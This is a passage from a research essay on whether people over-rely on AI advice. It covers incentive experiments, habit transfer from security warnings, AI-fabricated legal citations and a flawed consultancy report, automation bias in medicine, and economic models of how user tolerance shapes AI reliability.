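When money was at stake, people asked for less advice and got more answers right, but the effects were modest. People with AI and money at stake declined to answer far less often than people with neither. The figures imply that those with AI and money at stake got about 76% of the questions wrong and lost around 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

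The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically. With stakes, correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, and the share of questions people declined rose from 1% to 7%. When participants heard about the stakes only once, at the start, correct answers with AI still rose from 10% to 17%, but people were no more willing to decline.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, relying on it can't count as sensible delegation. But participants had little way of knowing how bad it was. Someone who believed the AI was right 70% of the time would expect to gain 4 cents by repeating its answer and nothing by declining. That belief would have been plausible, since the newer models the researchers tried were often right on every question but one. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out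 of 100, against 38 for people without AI. If people are already fairly sure, higher stakes give them little reason to decline.

Higher stakes may even make people follow bad advice more often. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures built from blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then the same images with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. One group was told that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening and offered £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it. The analysis covered 52 people.

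The high-stakes group spent longer on its diagnoses with AI but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. This was not because the bonus favored following the AI. Someone who always followed it would have scored 70%, enough for about two thirds of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one.

In Johnson's study, among people in the low-stakes group whose first diagnosis was right and who then saw wrong advice, the odds of keeping that diagnosis were 3.09 times as high for each standard deviation of extra deliberation time. High stakes multiplied that factor by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so extra time apparently neither helped nor hurt. Johnson reports that under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates seem to show a milder effect than that.

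This experiment is also the weakest of the three. It was small, and each person saw only 12 wrong diagnoses. The median importance rating for the task was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the larger bonus and the frightening description may not have made the task feel more important. Something else, such as the stricter accuracy target, may explain the difference.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways that could affect how people respond to stakes:

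| | Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Marcoccia and colleagues, experiments with stakes | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 450 | 2,508 | 52 |
| Money at stake | $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | £1.50 or £4.50 for the session |
| How often the AI was wrong | About half the time | Almost always | 30% of the time |
| Feedback on answers | After each answer, with the pay | None | In practice only |
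| Effect of higher stakes | People rejected more wrong advice | People got more answers right | People accepted more wrong advice |

Feedback may be the most important difference. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, only the people paid for correct answers were told whether each answer was right, so they could discover that the AI was often wrong. That should make them trust it less, whatever the stakes. Because pay and feedback always came together, the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 20% to 42% came from the pay. At work, people who use a wrong answer may find out months later or never, so higher stakes alone would probably have a smaller effect.

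It also matters whether people can judge the answer themselves. Thinking harder about the bat and the ball gives someone a good chance of noticing that 10 cents is wrong, but it helps little with the color of a uniform in a half-forgotten film. In the cost-benefit rule for checking, higher stakes increase *L*, the loss from an error, which makes a more laborious check worthwhile, but they don't by themselves increase *d*, the chance that the check catches the error. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow faulty advice, which fits this explanation.

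On hard questions, *d* may be low even for people who are paying attention. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which is too small to rule out chance. The help worked mainly by getting people to adopt correct answers rather than catch wrong ones. The researchers did not vary the stakes, but a bonus seems unlikely to help someone recognize an error they lack the knowledge to see.

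Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because it lets them share the responsibility. If so, higher stakes could reduce overreliance on AI for tasks people understand and increase it for tasks they don't. None of the three experiments tested this by varying stakes and difficulty together.

How people were paid may also have mattered. In the puzzle and film experiments, every correct answer was worth a fixed amount. Johnson's larger bonus began to shrink below 90% accuracy and disappeared at 75%. Between those points, each correct diagnosis was worth about 75 pence, but someone who expected to score below 75% had nothing to gain from getting one more right. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't know how accurate they were. None of the experiments paid people specifically for overriding the AI correctly. *When Thinking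 Pays Off* (2025) notes that the effect of incentives on people who decide with AI advice remains largely unexplored.

Two of the experiments also used an AI that was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an everyday tool. This makes overreliance easier to measure, but it means figures such as 80% are not estimates of how often people follow bad advice at work, where errors are probably rarer and may be more plausible than an answer designed to be wrong.

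The sums were small, though participants in the film experiments could lose up to 60 cents, more than their base payment of £0.30. Larger stakes are rare in this research. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found only one study with an inherently risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examined 22 studies, 20 of which used laypeople or online crowd workers. A lawyer who could lose a license may respond much more strongly than a participant who could lose 10 cents.

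The film experiments are the best evidence on stakes alone, because they were large and changed the stakes without adding feedback. They suggest that people respond to the stakes, but that much of the overreliance remains when the stakes are small.

### Do habits carry over to costly work?

None of these experiments first got people used to skipping checks. The closest test of whether such a habit carries over comes from computer security research. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) studied whether people who click away harmless notices pay less attention to a security warning they have never seen before.

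Researchers recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, a notice showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Some participants saw a simulated security message after their first picture, before they had seen any score notices. Others saw it after 15 pictures, when they had already dismissed 14 notices. Participants believed the pictures came from real websites, so accepting the message's request seemed to carry some risk to their own computers.

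The 14 clicks made participants much more likely to accept a message that looked much like the notices. The statistical model implies that about 25% accepted one such message, a request for access to their location, if they saw it first, and about 46% if they saw it after the notices. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that rise was weaker. Acceptance did not increase for two messages that looked quite different from the notices, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that could contain malicious code.

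Tiredness does not seem to explain the results. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and they reacted to it about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have become absorbed in the sorting task or learned where to click. The messages also differed in content, so appearance may not be the only reason the habit spread to some and not others. A later paper, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that also found that the habit spread. It spread less when warnings looked different or required a different response.

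This result is worrying for AI because a chatbot presents a holiday plan and a contract clause in the same window and in much the same confident prose. If habits spread between things that look alike, people could easily carry a habit of skipping checks from one to the other. The same may be true of coding agents, which can ask for permission to run a harmless command and a destructive one in identical boxes. But dismissing a notice takes a second and hardly any thought, while deciding whether to compare a contract with its source is more deliberate, and people may decide afresh each time.

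People carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each answer, participants saw whether the assistant had been right, then estimated its chance of being right next time.

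Participants who ended one task with a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy also started the next task with a higher estimate, by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10. They then revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, and they let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate. A good run on easy work could therefore make people rely too much on an AI when they first give it something harder.

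Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational approach, which seems too strict, because an assistant that is good at one task may well be better than average at others. They also measured beliefs about accuracy, not habits of checking, and every task had the same small stakes. A mistaken belief is easier to fix than a habit, because telling people the true error rate might be enough.

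Other studies suggest that people trust an AI more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least to draft an email, and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve its work, apparently because a sent email can't be taken back. They trusted it most when it only made a recommendation. But how much the students said they needed to verify its output did not differ significantly between tasks, and the study was very small.

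Trust also seems to spread more easily to simple work than to difficult work. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that people who saw a robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with easier ones, but not the reverse. This is mildly reassuring only where high-stakes work is also difficult, and high-stakes work is often easy, as copying a drug dose is no harder than copying a phone number.

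A robot experiment shows that high stakes don't always make people more cautious. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide people badly. It led them away from the marked doorway they had come in by, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

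The result is better evidence that people under pressure may defer to whatever seems to be in charge than that their experience with the robot in the calm task carried over to the dangerous one. People who had seen the robot fail in the calm task followed it through the smoke just as often as those who had not. If that experience had shaped their behavior, they should have followed it less.

### An experiment that would settle it

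No experiment found so far has let people get used to accepting generative AI output in low-stakes work and then tested them on high-stakes work. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could hire office workers for three weeks and give them an AI assistant for summarizing reports. For the first two weeks, one group would lose part of a bonus for each error they passed on, and the other would lose nothing. Both groups would do the same number of summaries, and the assistant would be equally accurate for both.

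In the third week, everyone would do the same task with a day's pay at stake, such as preparing summaries for a purchasing decision. The task would include a few planted errors. If people from the low-stakes group opened the original reports less often and missed more errors than the others, their habit would have carried over. If some people from each group prepared low-stakes summaries that week instead, the experiment would also measure how checking changes with the stakes.

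Researchers would need to tell everyone the assistant's true error rate before the third week. Otherwise the groups might check differently because they believed different things about its accuracy, as in the study by Biswas and colleagues. They would also need to record checks separately from errors caught, because the group that had money at stake from the start would have had more practice at finding errors. Some participants could do the work with money at stake in a different program, to test whether a change in appearance weakens the habit, as it did with security warnings.

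Studies should use a real assistant that people are free to ignore. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a hypothetical AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult an assistant.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than Johnson's. Suppose the habit reduced the share of people who catch a planted error from 50% to 40%. With one such error per person, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, two weeks of practice might not form the kind of habit that a year of uneventful summaries could, so a null result would be less informative than a positive one.

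## What has happened where unchecked output reached professional and public work?

Lawyers have repeatedly cited court decisions that don't exist, which shows that high stakes are not enough to make people check. A mistake in a brief puts a client's case at risk, and possibly the lawyer's license to practice, and an opponent will read the brief looking for mistakes.

### Invented citations in court

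In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fakes instead of correcting them. Asking the same chatbot for the text of a decision is an extreme case of a second check that misses what the first one missed.

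Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

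Most of the people involved are not lawyers. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counts 668 US cases in 2026 up to 27 July. Of these, 405 involved people representing themselves, 256 involved lawyers and four involved judges. People without a lawyer often have no access to a commercial legal database and may not know that AI can invent a case, so many of them lacked the means to check.

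In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 US cases up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. This doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because they also make up most of the profession. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs small and large firms file.

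### Why the lawyers did not check

A lawyer's failure to check AI output supports the claim that acceptance turns into a habit if the lawyer stopped checking because earlier output was fine, but not if the lawyer had no time or didn't know that the tool could invent cases.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects the explanations lawyers gave to judges. Several pleaded ignorance, including a California lawyer fined $10,000 who had not known that AI often fabricates sources. Others said they lacked time. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file and never properly reviewed his paralegal's draft. Most often, the lawyers blamed an assistant, and whoever signed the brief had assumed that the person who drafted it had checked the citations.

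The clearest case of complacency is a lawyer in Washington, DC, who had used a legal research company's AI tool since the previous summer and "never had a problem" with it. The lawyer ignored the company's warning to double-check citations and pasted the results into a brief. Repeated success seems to have made the lawyer less careful about checking, as research on automation complacency would predict.

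These explanations are weak evidence about causes, because each lawyer was trying to persuade a judge to be lenient and may have preferred to cite ignorance or a bereavement than admit to not usually checking. Ignorance has also become harder to believe. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

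A lawyer can also know that AI invents cases but wrongly believe that a particular product checks for them. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI believed that the platform was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself, so she thought the output had been checked rather than deciding that unchecked output was good enough.

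None of these accounts records how the lawyer handled earlier, less important work. They show that unchecked output reaches high-stakes work, but not that a habit formed on minor work was the cause.

### Counting failures without knowing how much AI people use

By Langham's count, US cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. Langham calls this a "rapid acceleration of errors", but the count can rise even while AI becomes more reliable and its users more careful, if they use it more. For example, if lawyers went from writing 1,000 briefs with AI to writing 10,000, and the share containing an invented case fell from 2% to 0.5%, the number of bad briefs would still rise from 20 to 50.

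AI use in courts has certainly grown, though nobody knows exactly how much. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from US federal courts. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test they relied on did not include legal writing. The criticism is fair, but Shah and Levy partly answer it. Their detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so it rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI, though it may still miss a lot of AI text.

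Estimates for other courts vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

At the pace of early 2026, US cases would reach about 1,170 for the year, more than 100 times the 2023 figure, while the share of complaints with AI text grew 18-fold. Taken at face value, these uncertain figures imply that failures per AI-assisted filing have risen about sixfold. That is hard to believe, since the models of 2023 invented citations far more often than later ones. The apparent rise probably reflects the fact that judges and opponents started looking for fakes and Charlotin started collecting the decisions. The mix of users has changed too. Shah and Levy found that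 people representing themselves brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of 11%.

Counting AI hallucinations as a share of all court cases understates how often AI-written arguments contain them. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, puts the rate at one documented case per 41,000 US court cases since 2023, or about 0.002%. Most of those 41,000 probably involved no AI-written argument. If one in twenty did, the rate would be about one in 2,000, still counting only the errors that someone caught. Nobody has measured the share of AI-supplied citations that are wrong and still get filed, which is the figure that matters for checking.

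### Is the flow slowing?

The latest figures are more encouraging. Robert reports that Charlotin's database contains 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. If AI use kept rising during the year, the failure rate fell faster than the number of cases.

Part of the drop comes from delay, because Charlotin finds some decisions weeks or months after courts issue them. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. By 23 November there were 150 more, but only 117 cases in the database date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The fourth-quarter figure will rise as more decisions are found. The fall from 462 to 376 is probably at least partly real, since late additions would have to close a gap of 86.

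Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The best published test of that idea is *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for the earliest models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The test stops too early to settle the question, since the models of 2026 may well do better.

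Newer models in this test also put more citations in each document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake at a 6.57% error rate, and about a 22% chance at a 1.23% rate.

It is hard to attribute the decline to penalties. According to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), penalties grew as cases multiplied, reaching about $110,000 in an Oregon case, and Charlotin was still reporting a rising rate of cases in April 2026. Large penalties are also rare. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of 587 US cases involving lawyers, and the median amount was $3,000.

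Courts punished a smaller share of cases in 2026 than in 2025, although Langham describes an ongoing crackdown. They imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 59 to 21. The proportion of people representing themselves hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the difference. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in penalties. Cases might also have grown even faster without penalties, so these figures don't prove that penalties are useless.

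The count could also fall because the remaining errors are harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points to tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Such concessions are harder to catch than a made-up case, which a free search can expose, because finding them takes a lawyer who knows the client's case. They may also never appear in any court's decision.

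### Who catches the errors

When a lawyer doesn't check citations, the work falls to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, who never agreed to do it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite a series of rulings in which courts complained that these people are badly placed to verify citations. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the fake citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. In a Delaware case, the court itself found the fake citations in a brief. A local lawyer on that brief said he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

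Law is one of the fields where a fake is most likely to be discovered because, unlike in most offices, the other side has a strong interest in finding mistakes and can look up most of the cited decisions. The large number of court cases involving fakes therefore partly reflects good oversight, and a field with no such cases may simply have nobody checking.

Courts have not accepted mostly accurate citations as good enough. In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges were not impressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes. Many of the fakes were in papers the lawyer filed after being alerted to the problem.

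### Police, prosecutors and a government report

At least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked it for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the method, and the officer was taken off frontline duty.

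The officer in this case wanted a moving statement, and that was the standard set in the prompt. A statement can easily be moving without being what the witness would have said. Time pressure and ignorance of AI's mistakes don't explain the case well.

In another case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. People who search the web may now get AI output without choosing to use AI, and so without considering whether to check it.

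The best-documented failure outside the courts is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department commissioned it in December 2024 to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). The contract was worth about A$440,000. People on benefits had a lot at stake but had no part in writing or approving the report.

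The report the department published on 4 July 2025 contained references to academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department had removed them. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. He could spot them because he knew the people and their work.

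Fortune (2025) reports that Rudge alerted the media. Emails released by the department (DEWR) show that a deputy secretary forwarded a journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day. In early October the department quietly replaced the report. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the new version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte (2025) apologized in a letter to the department's secretary and refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract.

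The invented references could have come from an author who was rushed, who habitually skipped checks, or who thought a colleague would do them, so the case is poor evidence for any one of these explanations. It is better evidence about review, because a large consulting firm and its government client, both with money and staff, let through errors that a search for the titles would have exposed and that an outsider caught without being paid to look.

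### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors usually examine the scan or the patient themselves, so overreliance in medicine often means abandoning a correct judgment rather than skipping a check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

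The radiologists would have misread some of those images without any suggestion, so the wrong advice didn't cause every error. They were also reading test images, and no patient depended on their answers. Still, they were doing their own job rather than solving puzzles for a bonus, and their expertise protected them only partly, as it did the dermatology professionals whose results Liu reanalyzed.

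Doctors who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations done without the tool. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

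A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. The study had no comparison group of centers that never introduced the tool.

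Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have come to expect the tool to point things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. Such a lapse might fade after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining.

No one looks for a missed growth the way an opposing lawyer looks for a fake citation. The patient goes home with a normal result, and the error may be discovered only years later, if the growth becomes a cancer. Hospitals could learn more by introducing such tools at randomly chosen dates, comparing centers that have them with centers still waiting, and having a second doctor review recordings of some examinations.

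## Would tolerant users lead companies to supply less reliable AI?

A lawyer looking for precedents and a family planning a holiday may use the same AI model. An invented court decision can cost the lawyer thousands of dollars, while a wrong opening time wastes an afternoon for the family. If most of a company's customers are like the family, the company may have little reason to pay for the reliability the lawyer needs.

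Economic theory is fairly clear about when tolerant users would lead companies to supply less reliable AI. Much depends on whether the market is pooled, so that tolerant and demanding users get the same product, or segmented, so that they can buy different levels of quality.

### One product for everyone

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a pooled market in which competing sellers buy answers from AI developers and resell them. Each seller announces a price and which AI model it uses, then decides how much effort to put into checking the answers. Customers can't observe that effort, but they notice when they get a wrong answer, and then leave for good.

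Sellers check only because they fear losing customers and the future profit those customers would bring. A seller who skips the checks saves money today but loses more customers than one who checks. Sellers will therefore check only if the price includes some profit, because a seller who merely breaks even loses nothing when a customer leaves.

In the paper's numerical example, a tolerant user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, while a demanding user gains 3 and loses 10. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one is therefore worth 2.5 to the tolerant user and 13 to the demanding one. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% is worth 0.18 × 2.5 = 0.45 per answer to the tolerant user and 0.18 × 13 = 2.34 to the demanding one, before subtracting anything they pay for the improvement.

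Sellers can use a cheap AI model that is wrong 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer, or a more accurate one that is wrong 13% of the time and costs 0.30. Checking effort of *x* multiplies the error rate by exp(−0.7*x*) and costs *x*<sup>2</sup>/8. Cutting the cheap model's error rate from 20% to 2% by checking alone would cost 1.35 per answer. That is much less than the improvement is worth to a demanding user, but three times what it is worth to a tolerant one.

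Because everyone gets the same contract, sellers compete by offering whatever suits the average user best. A larger share of demanding users makes the average user care more about errors. Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that, for a given AI model, checking effort then rises. Solving their equations with the values above gives these results:

| Share of demanding users | AI model used | Checking effort | Error rate | Price |
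|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cheap | 0.88 | 10.8% | 0.32 |
| 10% | Cheap | 1.11 | 9.2% | 0.41 |
| 25% | Cheap | 1.41 | 7.5% | 0.55 |
| 27% | Cleaner | 0.99 | 6.5% | 0.64 |
| 50% | Cleaner | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.82 |
| 75% | Cleaner | 1.46 | 4.7% | 0.88 |
| 100% | Cleaner | 1.91 | 3.4% | 1.17 |

Sellers switch to the cleaner model when demanding users exceed about 26% of the market. After the switch, they put less effort into checking because the answers need it less, but the error rate still falls.

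While any tolerant users remain in the shared contract, the error rate can't fall below about 4.7%. Reducing it further would raise the price above what an answer is worth to them, and they would stop buying. (Iyidogan and Ozkes report that effort levels off at about 1.97 and put the error rate there below 2%. Their own formula gives about 5% for the cheap model and 3.3% for the cleaner one.)

In this market, tolerant users make AI less reliable for everyone else, while demanding users make it more reliable and more expensive than tolerant users would choose.

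### Would the market stay pooled?

Iyidogan and Ozkes assume a single contract for all users. They don't show that sellers would choose to offer one, and their own numbers suggest that a rival could profit by offering some of those users a different contract.

In the market with 10% demanding users, everyone pays 0.41 for answers that are wrong 9.2% of the time. A rival could use the cleaner model, check enough to get the error rate down to 5.6%, and charge 0.74. Demanding users would gain about 1.5 per answer after paying, compared with 1.4 under the shared contract. Tolerant users would gain only about 0.1 instead of 0.4, so they would stay with the shared contract. The rival would not need to know which users were demanding, because only they would choose to pay more.

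Once the demanding users had left, the others would get a cheaper and less reliable product, with an error rate near 10.8%. It would be worse by the lawyer's standards, but tolerant users would prefer it at that price.

Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get AI that is more heavily checked and more expensive. This conclusion depends on some segmentation, because it treats lawyers as a separate market. If lawyers had to share a contract with holiday planners, their high stakes would count only in proportion to their numbers.

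### The customer who might leave

A company with little competition may offer only one product even when its customers would like two. In 1975, the economist Michael Spence analyzed how such a company chooses quality. He argued that prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. In *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, Weyl (2009) restates the result, saying that the company responds to its marginal customers, who are close to leaving, and not to the average customer.

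A hypothetical AI company has 1 million professional subscribers and 10 million casual ones, all on the same plan. It could make its model more reliable for $15 million a month. The improvement would be worth $20 a month to each professional and $1 to each casual subscriber, or $30 million in total, so it should go ahead. But the company leaves the model as it is, because it can raise the price by only $1 without losing casual subscribers, which would bring in $11 million. A $20 increase would bring in $20 million from the professionals, but the company would lose the fees that casual subscribers already pay.

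Weyl uses American Express as an illustration. The most loyal cardholders care most about how many shops accept the card, but the company focuses more on people who are about to use another card, so it puts too little effort into signing up shops. Weyl presents this as an intuitive story, without evidence that American Express behaves this way.

The marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, is sometimes the demanding one. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's example, an answer from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time is worth 0.5 to a tolerant user and 0.4 to a demanding user, before subtracting the price. The demanding user would leave first, so a company that wanted to keep both would have to reduce errors. Below an error rate of about 19%, the tolerant user would leave first. At 2%, an answer is worth 0.95 to the tolerant user and 2.74 to the demanding user, who would stay even if the company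 stopped improving the AI. A company with one plan may therefore work hard to make a poor AI good enough for demanding users such as lawyers, then lose interest in improving it once they have subscribed.

### Selling several levels of quality

The obvious solution is to sell more than one product. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) shows that a monopolist that knows how many customers of each kind it has, but can't tell them apart, offers a menu of qualities and prices and lets them choose.

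Suppose each unit of quality is worth $4 to a tolerant buyer and $6 to a demanding one, and a product of quality *q* costs *q*<sup>2</sup>/2 dollars to make. The ideal quality is 4 for the tolerant buyer and 6 for the demanding one, because at those levels another unit costs as much to make as it is worth to the buyer. If the company sells quality 4 for $16, the most a tolerant buyer would pay, it can charge at most $28 for quality 6, because at any higher price demanding buyers would choose the cheaper product.

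The company can earn more by making the cheaper product worse. If it cuts that product's quality to 2 and charges $8 for it, demanding buyers find it less tempting, and the company can charge them $32 for the better product. It earns $2 less from each tolerant buyer and $4 more from each demanding one.

If there are equal numbers of tolerant and demanding buyers, the company makes the most profit by setting the cheaper product's quality at 2. If there are four tolerant buyers for every demanding one, it cuts that quality only to 3.5, because it has more to lose from offering tolerant buyers a bad product. If there are two demanding buyers for every tolerant one, it stops serving tolerant buyers. Demanding buyers get quality 6 in all three cases.

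This is almost the reverse of the worry about good-enough AI. The company reduces quality for tolerant buyers because of the demanding ones, and the most demanding buyers get the same quality they would have had in a competitive market. But they pay heavily for it, and Mussa and Rosen find that they lose more from the monopoly than any other buyers.

### When the best version costs the same however many people use it

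Mussa and Rosen assume that each unit costs money to produce, as with cars. A software company instead develops the best version once, then copies it or switches features off at almost no cost. Dall’Ara and Sartori (2026) adapt the model to such products in *Screening in digital monopolies* and find that even the top version is worse than it should be.

When the company improves its top version, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to that version's least keen buyer. Its extra revenue is that amount multiplied by the number of buyers. Spence's problem therefore arises again among premium customers, since some of them would have paid more.

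The AI company with 11 million subscribers could offer the improvement only in a separate professional plan and charge $20 more for it. This would bring in $20 million, enough to cover the $15 million cost. Including the improvement in the casual plan as well might cost nothing more, but professionals would then have less reason to pay extra. The company therefore has a motive to withhold reliability from casual users even when providing it would add no cost.

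Another 10 million casual subscribers would not stop the company from making the improvement, because the professionals would still pay $20 for it. It follows from Dall'Ara and Sartori's formula that adding tolerant users can't lower the quality of the top version. But that quality can fall if demanding users become tolerant. If half the professionals got used to errors and would now pay only $1 for the improvement, the company could collect $10 million from the other half or $11 million by charging everyone $1, and neither amount would cover the cost.

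The claim about habits is connected to the claim about markets because professionals who learn to accept errors take away the revenue that pays for a separate professional product. Casual users who never cared about errors do that product little harm.

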